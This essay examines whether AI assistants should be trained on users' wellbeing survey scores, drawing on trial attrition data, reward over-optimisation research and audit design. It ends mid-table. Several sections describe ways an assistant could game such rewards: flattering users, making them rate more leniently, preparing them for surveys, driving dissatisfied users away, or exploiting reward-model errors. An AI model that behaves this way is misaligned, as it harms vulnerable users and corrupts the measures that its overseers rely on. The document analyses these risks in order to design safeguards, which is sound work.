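Trials of mental-health apps lose many participants within weeks. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) combined 169 trials with 41,807 participants. By the end of the intervention, typically after about six weeks, 28.0% of people given the app had dropped out, compared with 23.7% of the control groups. The reviewers judged that only 47% of the trials had a low risk of bias from dropout. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* also found higher dropout in the intervention groups across 41 chatbot trials, where attrition was about 18% in short studies and 27% in long ones.

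The imbalance matters because a randomised trial relies on its groups being alike. If more people leave the app group, and they are the ones who haven't improved, those who remain will look better than the comparison group even if the app does nothing.

Users who leave early can also be missing from a company's evidence about its own product. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang et al., 2025), a study of Slingshot AI's therapy app Ash, reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305. To be included, users needed a starting score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, no sign of needing more intensive care, and at least one later survey. Some of the others failed the clinical criteria, so 305 out of 1,808 isn't a response rate. But anyone who tried Ash, felt worse and left before the next survey is absent from the results.

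The average PHQ-9 total fell from 15.5 to 10.2 over ten weeks, and only 3.8% of users got worse on that scale. But only 160 of the 305 users completed the surveys. In their main model of how users changed, the researchers assumed that answers were missing at random. They checked whether age, income, starting score, last recorded score or several other factors predicted who would stop answering, and none did significantly.

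That is somewhat reassuring, but a person's last recorded score can't show what happened after they stopped answering. If the 160 had improved by the reported 5.3 points and the other 145 not at all, the average improvement would be about 2.8. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since 22.3% of the users who stopped holding sessions before the sixth week had already improved, so some people leave because they no longer need help. The share who got worse is harder to trust, because people who are getting worse have a strong reason to leave.

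Companies tend to leave out details about who answered when they summarise results. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot AI reports that 72% of Ash users became less lonely and 75% felt more socially connected, but does not mention how many answered.

### Changing when and how to ask

A developer can try to prevent missing answers or correct for them afterwards. But survey researchers designed the usual methods for populations that don't react to them, whereas training would keep adjusting the assistant towards whatever raises the corrected score.

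Random timing makes it harder for an assistant to prepare users for the survey, as long as it can't predict the date. Suppose a warm chat raises a user's life rating by 1 point for one evening. If the survey always appears on the fourteenth day, a warm chat that day raises the reported score by the full point. If the survey could appear on any of the fourteen days, one warm chat raises the score by only 0.07 on average. But under continued training, the assistant could regain the full point by being warm every evening, as it was with Helen. A randomly timed survey also still misses users who have left, unless it reaches them by email or phone.

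Payment helps if it persuades unhappy users who would otherwise stay silent, but it might mostly persuade other users. In the example, suppose a payment raises the old model's response rates from 50% to 80% among users who improved, but only from 20% to 25% among those who got worse. The overall response rate rises from 38% to 58%, but the share of replies showing improvement also rises, from 79% to 83%, which is further from the true share. The National Academies similarly warn that, in surveys generally, extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may even increase bias.

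A developer would do better to spend the money on a small random sample of users and seek replies from nearly all of them, including those who have deleted the app. Training would then have less scope to raise the average score by changing who replies, but the remaining missing replies could still matter. If 5% of the sample never answer and are 1 standard deviation worse off than the rest, the average of the replies is 0.05 standard deviations too high. The six-month trial in the earlier example was meant to detect a difference of that size between two versions.

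### Correcting for silence afterwards

Other methods adjust the result to account for missing answers. The table shows their results for the two models from the example. The third row assumes that the developer once tracked down every user of the old model who hadn't answered and learned the true response rates.

| Method | Old model | New model | Model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share who improve | 60% | 50% | Old |
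| Replies only | 79% | 83% | New |
| Reweighting with the old model's response rates | 60% | 67% | New |
| Worst-case bounds | 30–92% | 25–95% | Neither |
| Silence counted as getting worse | 30% | 25% | Old |

Reweighting by response probability counts each report as 1/p reports, where p is the probability that the user responds. A good report has a 50% chance of arriving, so it counts as 2, and a bad report has a 20% chance, so it counts as 5. The old model's 300 good and 80 bad reports become 600 and 400, which are the correct totals. But the new model has lowered the response rate of users who got worse to 10%, so each of its bad reports should count as 10. With the old weights, good reports make up 67% of the new model's weighted total, compared with 60% for the old model, so training would still favor the new model.

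In practice, the developer wouldn't start with the right weights either. The recommender in *USM* reweights answers using each person's probability of answering, which it estimates from information about the user and the video. This corrects for missing answers only if, among people with the same recorded details, the satisfied and dissatisfied are equally likely to answer. The method of Lafférs and colleagues relaxes that assumption by using people's ratings of the interview. If a developer adopted this method, an assistant that made the form seem pleasant could make users who didn't answer look happier.

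A related approach is to fill in the missing scores with predictions, but the results can depend heavily on the assumptions behind those predictions. *Measuring Psychological Change during Cognitive Behaviour Therapy in Primary Care*, a Polish study of 238 patients, compared several methods. When the researchers predicted missing scores from the patterns in the recorded ones, patients improved by 9.5 points on average. When they assumed that patients who left had stayed at their last recorded score, the average improvement was 6.9 points.

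Some developers, including YouTube, already train on predicted answers. Most users of the customer-support bot in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) didn't say whether it had solved their problem. The team predicted the missing answers from clues such as a click on "None of the above", and found that training on the predictions gave better results on held-out data. A wellbeing developer could similarly predict answers from what users write. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of the programmers' messages, over 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. However, an assistant trained on such predictions could score well by getting people to write more cheerfully.

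Worst-case bounds avoid all assumptions about why people are silent. The developer first supposes that every silent user got worse, then that every one improved, and reports the resulting range for the share of users who improved. The range is 30% to 92% for the old model and 25% to 95% for the new one. The true figures must lie within these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which model is better. They would be guaranteed not to overlap only if fewer than 5% of each model's users were silent. Training also requires a single number to increase, so the developer would have to pick a point in the range. The cautious choice is the lower end, which means counting every silent user as a bad outcome.

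This rule removes the advantage of driving unhappy users away, because Ines would count as a failure whether she reported a worse score or deleted the app. It also favours the right model in the example, but only because the response rate among improved users stayed the same. Suppose a third model helps 500 people, as the second did, but keeps reminding cheerful users about the survey until 70% of those who improved reply. It collects 350 good reports from 1,000 users and scores 35%, ahead of the old model's 30%.

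The rule also counts someone who feels better, deletes the app and forgets about the survey as a failure, the same as someone who stops responding during a crisis. The assistant would therefore earn more reward by keeping recovered users around until the next survey, even if they no longer needed its help.

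## Is a wellbeing reward still better than the alternatives?

Developers have to train assistants on some reward, and the ones they already use have hazards too, so the case for a wellbeing reward depends mostly on how it compares with them. Cheng's group found that people prefer advice that leaves them less willing to apologise, and OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model after adding thumbs ratings to its rewards.

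An assistant trained on approval can even leave users worse off than if they had done nothing. In the shopping experiment described earlier, Liang and colleagues also scored the 200 participants' outcomes. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. People whose assistant had learned from immediate ratings averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, while those whose assistant had learned from hindsight ratings averaged 0.43.

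### An opt-in mode

Anderson and colleagues make the fullest case for a change. They argue that people trust therapists and mentors with long-term problems partly because these advisers will say unwelcome things, and that training on approval discourages this. They would keep training on approval for coding or summarising, where users can judge the result at once. For advice about life, they want every provider to offer at least one mode optimised for long-term wellbeing, which users can choose or ignore.

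Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. Helen, who asks every night whether her relationship will be all right, might choose the coach. The assistant would watch for repeated requests for reassurance, point out the pattern and ask whether she wants a different kind of help. Whenever it disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or goals she had stated, and she could overrule it or switch roles.

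The provider would follow up with willing users days or weeks later. It would first use their answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only where the measures had proved valid. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ greatly in cost.

The easiest alternatives to measure are features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check whether these features predict good outcomes.

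A more resource-intensive signal comes from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, the eventual outcome. Each reply's reward is the change in that prediction. If Helen's predicted life rating goes from 4.0 to 4.3, then 4.1, then 4.6, the three replies earn +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5. These add up to the overall change of 0.6, so the assistant can't collect extra reward by repeatedly lowering and raising the prediction. The method helps identify which replies mattered, but somebody still has to decide which outcome to predict.

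The signal that takes the most resources to collect comes from comparing whole conversations by their outcomes, favouring those that led to less regret or greater clarity. This avoids judging individual replies, but the developer has to collect outcomes over time.

Anderson and colleagues would combine these signals with separate targets for helpfulness and truthfulness, and set limits on failures such as manipulation. This is much more cautious than rewarding an assistant for lower PHQ-9 scores.

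Supporters of a wellbeing reward accept that follow-up answers are noisy, sparse and private, and reply that providers should collect as little as possible, only from volunteers. They add that optimizing for engagement and retention already shapes people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. That is a good reason to measure wellbeing, but a weaker reason to train on it. Comparing two versions of an assistant may need a few thousand people's answers, while learning which replies help could need millions.

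Supporters of a wellbeing reward answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the coach mode, can see what it is for and can leave it. They concede that labels and default settings can still steer people, and say providers should have these audited too. Critics also object that better product design would be enough. Supporters reply that a coach mode built on a model trained for approval would work against that model's training.

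One weakness of the plan is that it validates the follow-ups before training on them. That would show that they are good for evaluation, but not that they would stay valid once a model is trained on them. A measure can pass every test and still fail once it is optimised, as Meta's heart reactions did.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, support a similar change of aim. They argue that most work on making AI safe teaches models what to avoid, which can produce an assistant that breaks no rules but does little good. They want models to actively support flourishing, and they deliberately leave its definition open. Some philosophers identify a good life with pleasure, and others with satisfied desires, with goods such as friendship and knowledge, or with the exercise of virtue.

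A developer that rewards lower PHQ-9 depression scores has largely chosen its users' goal for them. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. They accept guidance towards users' own goals if the users have authorised it, but reject goals that a company sets for them. They also want long-term studies of whether an assistant builds people's abilities or makes them dependent. Both papers argue for an approach, but neither reports a model trained that way.

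### Is approval worse?

The answer depends on the hazard. The table compares what each reward would favour if a developer used it alone.

| Hazard | Approval of a reply | Time spent | PHQ-9 after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Rewarded at once | Rewarded if people return | Rewarded only if answers improve |
| Dependence | Rewarded indirectly | Rewarded directly | Rewarded if the assistant helps while people have it |
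| Distressing truths | Penalised if people dislike them | Penalised if people leave | Penalised if the distress lasts |
| Changing how people judge their lives | Little reward | Little reward | Rewarded if answers improve |

A wellbeing score does better on flattery and probably on dependence, but it may do worse on the last row. An assistant trained on thumbs ratings mainly has to please Ruth during the conversation, while one trained on her PHQ-9 answers can earn more reward by changing how she thinks about her sleep and her sister for two weeks. The assistant trained on PHQ-9 answers also needs to know more about her private life.

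Developers have options besides these three. In Constitutional AI, which Laukkonen and colleagues discuss, a model criticises its own replies using written principles, and the developer trains it on the results. The principles could forbid flattery, and Ruth wouldn't have to give a score. Anderson and colleagues make a good case against raw approval, but a wellbeing reward would also have to work better than a well-written set of principles, and nobody has compared the two.

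### How far can training push a proxy?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can push a reward model's score before true quality suffers. Human raters were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using up to 90,000 comparisons between replies. They then optimised a language model for a small model's score and checked the results against the large model's scores.

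Both scores rose at first. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score levelled off and then fell. In one method, the language model wrote n replies and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. True quality then followed

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true quality and d measures how far the choice of replies has moved from the original model's. The constant α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly it goes wrong. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain reaches its peak of 1 when d is 2, and is back to 0 when d is 4. Reinforcement learning gave a curve that also rose and fell, with log d in place of the second d.

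Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. In the earlier equation, S = W + E, suppose that E is independent of W and both follow a bell curve. Selecting replies for a higher S then raises W by a fixed share of the gain:

share = Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(E))

If E has three times the variance of W, W's share of the variance is a quarter, so a 4-point gain in the score brings a real gain of 1 point. Such a reward would be disappointing but never harmful. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies must have had a different kind of error.

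The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these failures arise because a reward compresses many human aims into one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. On this account, strong training then pushes a model towards unusual replies that were rare in the reward model's training data and that it scores inaccurately. For a wellbeing score, the dangerous errors are those an assistant can cause, such as overly lenient ratings from users.

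*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for reply length didn't fix it.

Scarce data makes over-optimisation worse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in the 2022 experiments did little better than guessing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore increase the gain by only about 41%. This slow growth favours wellbeing scores, because a developer might do better with a few answers about what matters than with a vast number of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

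But each answer has to carry enough information. Aouad and colleagues found much the same pattern after random noise had changed about a third of the labels, but wellbeing scores would be far noisier. In the six-month example, one conversation contributed 0.00028 standard deviations to a user's final rating. If two replies differed by that much, comparing two users' scores would identify the better reply about 50.01% of the time. More data would gradually reduce this noise, but it wouldn't correct a consistent bias towards the wrong thing.

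The researchers in these experiments could also see when the true score peaked. A developer that trains on the PHQ-9 sees only the proxy unless it measures wellbeing in some other way.

### Adding more measures

A developer could combine the PHQ-9 with scales for anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction. This would make it harder for an assistant to score well by targeting a few questions, and would help reveal whether it was replacing a user's friends. If the scores were added together, better sleep could still offset growing loneliness, so the developer might base the reward on whichever scale improved least.

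Combining scales works less well against errors they share. Suppose the error on each scale has a variance of 4, with 3 from causes specific to that scale and 1 from shared causes, such as leniency or a wish to please the assistant. Averaging four scales reduces the total variance to 1 + 3/4 = 1.75, but the shared part stays at 1, so it grows from a quarter of the total to more than half.

The same limit applies to averaging several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the result and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. But if all n models have learned from users who became more lenient, their average will be lenient too.

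Reports from other people could catch some of these shared errors. In *When AI Colludes* (2026), the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen objects that AI developers learn from the preferences of people whose condition nobody has assessed. Clinicians call it collusion when one of them accepts a patient's unreliable account without checking it, even if the patient is sincere. They normally compare what a patient says with what they observe, what relatives report and how the illness usually develops. For example, a patient facing detention may play down symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress.

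Tahseen's article is about training text and preference ratings, but the concern also applies to wellbeing scores. Suppose a man in a manic episode has stopped sleeping, is spending his savings and feels magnificent. He might rate his life at 10, though his sister would say he was doing badly, and the assistant would receive a high reward for encouraging him.

Reports from relatives and clinicians also have problems. A controlling husband might rate his wife's wellbeing as low because she has started to disagree with him. A friend may know little about a user's private distress. Most users have no clinician, and the therapists in the earlier experiment correctly identified only 1 of the 40 patients who got worse. Asking other people also exposes more of the user's life, and the loneliest users may have nobody to ask.

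Tahseen also proposes that clinicians write guidelines for when a reply that challenges a distorted account should be preferred to one that affirms it. Developers could then test whether clinicians apply the guidelines consistently and whether training on the clinicians' judgements improves the model. Tahseen describes these as first proposals that need testing.

### Weakening the reward

An assistant has less to gain from exploiting a wellbeing score if the score is only a small part of its reward. In Meta's experiment, a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts did less damage than a weight of 0.3, but it still nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye".

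Even a tiny weight on the wellbeing score can determine which reply training favours when the other rewards are equal. Suppose raters find an honest answer and a vaguely hopeful one equally helpful, but the hopeful one gets a higher wellbeing score. With a weight of 0.01, training still moves towards the hopeful answer, only more slowly. The small weight also reduces whatever good the score could do.

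*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a position paper on studying people's use of AI over time, suggests using long-term measures as either a reward or a constraint. As a constraint, the wellbeing score might only have to stay at its previous average while training improved helpfulness. The assistant would then gain nothing by pushing the score above that average. But it could still inflate the score to hide harm done elsewhere, and the average could hold steady even if a few users got much worse.

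Developers can also limit how much training changes the model. They usually measure this change with the KL divergence (the square of d in the earlier equation), which is 0 when the trained model gives every reply with its original probability and grows as those probabilities change. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that a weaker limit allows more harm from errors in the reward. In the 2022 experiments, though, a penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence.

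The limit also relies on extreme errors being rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward occasionally overrates a reply enormously, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original model and doing no more good than it did. The reward models they tested didn't seem to have such errors, but nobody has checked one trained on wellbeing scores.

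A limit on average KL divergence does little to protect a minority of users. Suppose the assistant gives 98% of users the same replies as before, but always gives the other 2% a harmful reply that it used to give them one time in 150. The KL divergence for that 2% is ln 150, or about 5, so the average over all users is only 0.1. Picking the better of two replies for every user would produce a divergence of up to 0.19. A strict limit could therefore block a general improvement while allowing the harm that Williams and colleagues observed in their simulations. Filters and extra safety examples also failed to prevent that harm reliably.

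### Penalising changed standards

The developer could try to subtract any gain that comes from a change in the user's standards:

reward = change in score − estimated change from new standards

A developer might estimate how much of a change in score comes from more lenient rating by asking users to rate the same short description of an invented person's life before and after using the assistant. If Ben rates that life 5 the first time and 7 the second, he has probably become more lenient, so the assistant would earn 0 for the rise in his own score from 5 to 7. Amara's own score also rises by 2 points after she finds a better job, but she still rates the invented life at 5, so the assistant would earn the full 2 points.

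This would reduce the incentive to get people to score generously. It might miss the change in Carla, who decided that work doesn't matter, because she could still judge other people's lives as before. An assistant could also learn to change people's standards in ways the description doesn't reveal.

The penalty would also discourage good changes. If the perfectionist learns in therapy to stop measuring herself against surgeons, the assistant might get no reward. People's goals also change over months for reasons unrelated to an assistant, as *Long-term Measurements* points out, so the developer would need to compare users with similar people who don't use the assistant to estimate its effect. The developer would still have to decide which changes people would endorse.

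### Rewarding the reply instead

The most promising alternative is to reward behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, without using the user's score. Anderson and colleagues' cheapest signal works this way. Jiao and colleagues, who also proposed the penalty for echoing a teenager's mood, suggest having a second model compare replies using two principles from cognitive behavioural therapy: separating feelings from facts and helping people solve problems themselves. When a teenager says that everyone at school hates her, a reply that asks what happened would rank above one that agrees. When someone wants reassurance about avoiding a party, asking what they have already tried would rank above telling them it's fine to stay at home.

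This removes much of the incentive to influence questionnaire answers, since they no longer affect the reward. Ines could delete the app without improving the assistant's record, and no one would have to wait two weeks or correct for her silence. It could also favour coaching Omar over calming him.

The assistant could still learn to imitate the behaviour without serving its purpose, for example by asking everyone for evidence. That might help someone who catastrophises but harm a woman who has just said that her partner is dangerous. The model that judges the replies would also miss some problems, and training could exploit those gaps. Jiao and colleagues haven't tested their design, and a technique that works when a good therapist uses it may not work when a chatbot applies it to millions of people.

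Someone would therefore have to check whether the rewarded behaviour improves people's lives. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest early signs such as a greater sense of competence, or finishing a task while learning to do it alone. If the developer kept replacing behaviours until the average PHQ-9 score improved, some of the pressure to optimise the score would return, though it would act much more slowly than in direct training.

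### When would each side be right?

A fair trial would compare assistants trained on approval, on wellbeing scores, and on written principles or therapeutic behaviours. It would randomly assign each volunteer to one assistant and try to follow everyone for at least a year, including those who stop using the app.

Supporters of a wellbeing reward would be right if its users also did better on outcomes that no reward had included. For example, interviewers who didn't know which assistant each person had used might rate these users as less depressed. Omar might handle a difficult conversation while locked out of his account, and Margaret might understand what her scan meant. The benefit would have to last as training continued, and the developer would need to stop training if these other outcomes began to worsen.

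Opponents of a wellbeing reward would be right if users improved only on the questionnaire, or if an assistant trained on principles did as well without learning from anyone's symptoms. Their objection would also stand if a few vulnerable users had become much worse and the developer couldn't find or protect them, even if the average had improved.

Without such a trial, the case for switching depends partly on what the developer trains on now. Time spent is a poor reward, so a cautious, opt-in wellbeing reward could well be an improvement for a company that trains a companion app on it. A company that already trains on careful principles has much less to gain from adding the score, which would create a new incentive to change how users judge their lives.

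## What is gained by keeping the scores out of training?

A developer that trains its assistant on written principles can still ask users how they are doing, and use the answers to check whether the principles work without training on them. The PHQ-9 is still flawed when used this way. Ruth may misread a question, or answer generously because she likes the assistant. But no algorithm has searched for assistant replies that cause these errors. A new version of the assistant could still make people's answers more generous, but only by accident.

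### Holding back the measure as well as the people

Machine-learning researchers protect their results in a similar way. Before training a program, they set aside part of their data as a test set. A program that has memorised its training examples will do well on those but badly on the test set, much as a pupil who has memorised past papers may do badly in a new exam.

A developer that trains an assistant on wellbeing scores has to test it with a measure kept out of training, as well as on new people. Suppose an assistant trained on the PHQ-9 answers of a million users learned to make people report milder symptoms than they have. It would do the same to a thousand new users, so testing them with the PHQ-9 would show a false improvement. OpenAI's favourable A/B tests before the GPT-4o release had this weakness.

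The developer also has to keep closely related measures out of training. If training rewards a life-satisfaction rating, the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, is a poor audit, because the same person fills in both and may have started answering both more leniently. The audit is most informative when the reward doesn't use any of the users' own reports of how they feel. Failing that, the audit could include an interview by someone who doesn't know which version of the assistant the person used.

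### An audit, step by step

A developer that wants to replace version 7 of its assistant with version 8 can publish the main outcome, the survey dates and its decision rule before surveying anyone, so that it can't pick a flattering result later. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance that at least one shows a change by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In their trial of two weeks without ChatGPT, Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by registering their predictions about loneliness and emotional state in advance, and by adjusting their other results for the number of outcomes tested.

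If the developer holds version 8 back only when a survey shows a statistically significant fall in wellbeing, version 8 will nearly always pass with a sample of 50 people, because a survey that small rarely finds one. A better rule is to release version 8 only if the results rule out a fall in wellbeing of more than, say, 0.05 standard deviations.

| Answers per version | Estimated change | Range that fits the data | Decision |
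|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | −0.01 | −0.07 to +0.05 | Hold back |
| 8,500 | −0.01 | −0.04 to +0.02 | Release |

The estimate is the same in both rows, but the smaller survey can't rule out the harm. The developer should also set a limit on the share of users who get much worse, since the average can hold steady even when some users do.

The developer then assigns consenting users to version 7 or version 8 at random and keeps them there for perhaps six months.

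Comparing two versions of the assistant can't reveal a harm that both cause. If each leaves people 0.1 standard deviations worse off than they would be without it, the difference between them is zero. Some people should therefore go without the assistant, where that is safe. The developer could ask some new applicants to wait, or pay existing users to stop using it. Zhao and colleagues gave their comparison group a one-day break instead of none, partly so that the groups would differ less in what they expected the study to find.

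An outside survey team contacts everyone in the audit by email or phone, including people who have deleted the app. The assistant has no access to the list of participants or the survey dates, so it can't prepare anyone for the survey. The team counts each person under the version of the assistant they were first given, even if they left after a day, and reports how many people didn't answer. It also gives some participants a task to do without the assistant, since someone who depends on it may feel fine for as long as they have it.

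Finally, the team tells the developer whether version 8 has met the rule. The people who train the model never see individual answers.

### Choosing among versions is weak training

A score left out of the reward can still shape a model if the developer uses it to choose between versions. If a developer builds 20 equally good versions and surveys a separate group of users about each, chance will put some average scores above the true value and some below. The typical size of this chance error is called the standard error. The highest of the 20 averages will, on average, be almost 1.9 standard errors above the true value.

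| Versions compared | Average excess of the best-looking one, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With 2,500 answers per version, the standard error is 0.02 standard deviations of users' scores, so the highest-scoring of 20 versions would look 0.037 standard deviations better than it is. This does users no harm, but the developer would announce an improvement that doesn't exist. The developer can avoid this by surveying a new sample of users about that version and reporting only the second result.

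Real versions would differ both in how much they help people and in how leniently they lead people to answer. Suppose the standard deviation between versions is 0.04 for real benefit, 0.03 for leniency and 0.02 for chance error, and the three vary independently. The highest-scoring of 20 versions then scores about 0.10 above the average version, and each source contributes to that gap in proportion to its variance.

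| Source of the apparent gain | Size | In a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | 0.055 | Remains |
| Lenient answers | 0.031 | Remains |
| Chance | 0.014 | Disappears |

More than half of the gain is real, so choosing versions this way does some good. But the gain that holds up in the fresh sample reflects leniency as well as benefit. If the developer builds 20 variants of the winner, picks the highest-scoring one and keeps repeating the process, both can accumulate.

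Choosing among versions of an assistant by their scores still optimises for the score, but very slowly. A choice among 20 versions conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about what raises the score. Four such choices a year convey at most about 17 bits, whereas a reward model can learn from millions of separate answers.

In practice there may be many more than four choices. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and that an update often combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. If each of those tests included a wellbeing survey, the score would influence dozens of decisions before the final audit began. Testing changes separately also doesn't replace testing them together, since each change in the sycophantic update had looked beneficial on its own.

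Staff can also carry information from the audit into training. An engineer who hears that version 8 scored badly on sleep may add a principle about bedtime advice, which might help users or only improve one answer on the form.

Rotating the questionnaires makes it harder to tune an assistant to any one of them. The auditor could keep a pool of depression scales and draw one only after the developer has finished the model. An assistant tuned to the PHQ-9's questions about sleep and appetite would gain less on a scale that gave those symptoms less weight. General leniency in users' answers would still improve scores on every scale in the pool. The auditor also couldn't easily compare one year with the next unless some users always got the same scale.

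The auditor also has to limit how often a developer can submit versions for testing. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Cutting the chance for each version to 0.5% lowers that 40% to about 5%, but requires larger surveys.

An auditor that reports only a pass or a fail reveals at most one bit of information each time, but the engineers can't tell from the result what went wrong. Machine-learning researchers face the same conflict and often keep two sets of held-out data, one to consult freely while they build and another for the final check. A developer could likewise run its own survey to look for problems and leave the audit to someone else.

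### What Anthropic asked its users

Anthropic's survey *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, could serve the first of these purposes. It examines how Claude users' wellbeing relates to their use of AI. As Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with records of their use. Anthropic asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge, how capable people felt, and how far they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit.

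| Measure | Correlation with deliberate use, March | Change by September (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | 0.29 | Not significant |
| Capability | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | Not significant |

The time people spent on Claude.ai had almost no relationship to any of the four. Just under 70% said their life was going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public.

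Even the strongest correlation in the table accounts for only about 13% of the variation in people's answers. It also links two self-ratings from the same survey, and some people rate themselves highly on everything. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Anthropic tried to allow for this tendency, and that the links with self-knowledge and relationships stayed fairly clear while the other two weakened.

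The fall in capability was three times as large, 0.27 points, among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no sign that changes in how much they used Claude explained it, and many young people start a course or a job in September. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it can't show whether AI played any part. Zhao and colleagues' trial provides some causal evidence on a similar question. People who gave up AI for a fortnight felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent two weeks after the break ended than people who gave it up for a day. The difference was not significant when the break ended, so a survey taken only then would have missed it.

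An audit that relies on self-ratings could miss people becoming less able to manage alone. In interviews about their skills, 15% of participants said that at least one had deteriorated, but they didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than other participants rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. Of the new skills that people described, 69% involved relying on AI. Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills objectively.

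Claude also changed between the two surveys. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. By September, the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to its work on sycophancy. But the surveys can't show whether the improvement helped users, because no comparison group kept using the older models.

Only 28% of the March participants answered in September. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, and Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, as saying that using validated ones would have been fairly easy. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng, puts the scales' internal consistency at 0.60 to 0.69. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions correlate, and researchers usually want at least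 0.7. The participants were all active, paying users, so the results exclude anyone who had already stopped using Claude.

The same article reports that Anthropic plans to follow a wider group of young people, beyond its own users, which could supply part of the missing comparison. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes how the team behind the study generally uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, develop new evaluations and improve products. For example, Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic when giving personal guidance and used the research in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. This is different from rewarding Claude for users' wellbeing scores. But a survey that guides development can't also be the final check on it, so Anthropic would still need a separate audit.

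OpenAI has also studied its users' wellbeing, in the joint project with MIT that included the month-long ChatGPT trial. According to MIT Media Lab, the project combined records of how people naturally use ChatGPT with a controlled experiment that could isolate causes. The routine A/B tests that OpenAI described in 2025 were much narrower, and someone whose depression was getting worse could look satisfied on every measure in those tests.

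### Scoring conversations without users

Another approach is to test how an assistant behaves towards simulated people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues collected 809 measures of good or bad behaviour, such as guiding a student towards their own solution. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, about six per measure for each model, and had a language model judge the results.

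The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on supporting users' learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. These results are a good reason to test real users' unaided skills, but they don't show that anyone has lost skills, because no real users took part.

Experts who reviewed some of the judge's verdicts agreed with 83.3% of them. This supports the judge's reading of the conversations, but it does not show that the behaviour improves people's lives. ImpactBench relies on earlier research and expert opinion for evidence of that, and a behaviour that helped students in an experiment may not help Helen or Margaret.

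MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* (ImpactBench) gives instructions for running and modifying the software, so a developer can test every version it builds without waiting or putting anyone at risk. This also makes the benchmark easy to optimise against, so it is better suited to finding problems early than to a final audit. If wellbeing scores kept out of training showed that real users were also better off with the versions that score higher on ImpactBench, developers could trust the benchmark more.

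### Useless or a target?

A sceptic could object that an audit fails whether or not anyone acts on it. If nobody does, it changes nothing. If the results decide which version people get, developers will try to improve them, and the audit will shape the assistant as a training reward would, only more slowly.

An audit may have no effect on what a company releases. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its evaluations of problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. It has since promised to change this.

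The risk of turning the scores into a target depends heavily on the rule for using them. The table compares three such rules, using the 20 equally good versions from earlier.

| Rule | Average excess of the released version, in standard errors |
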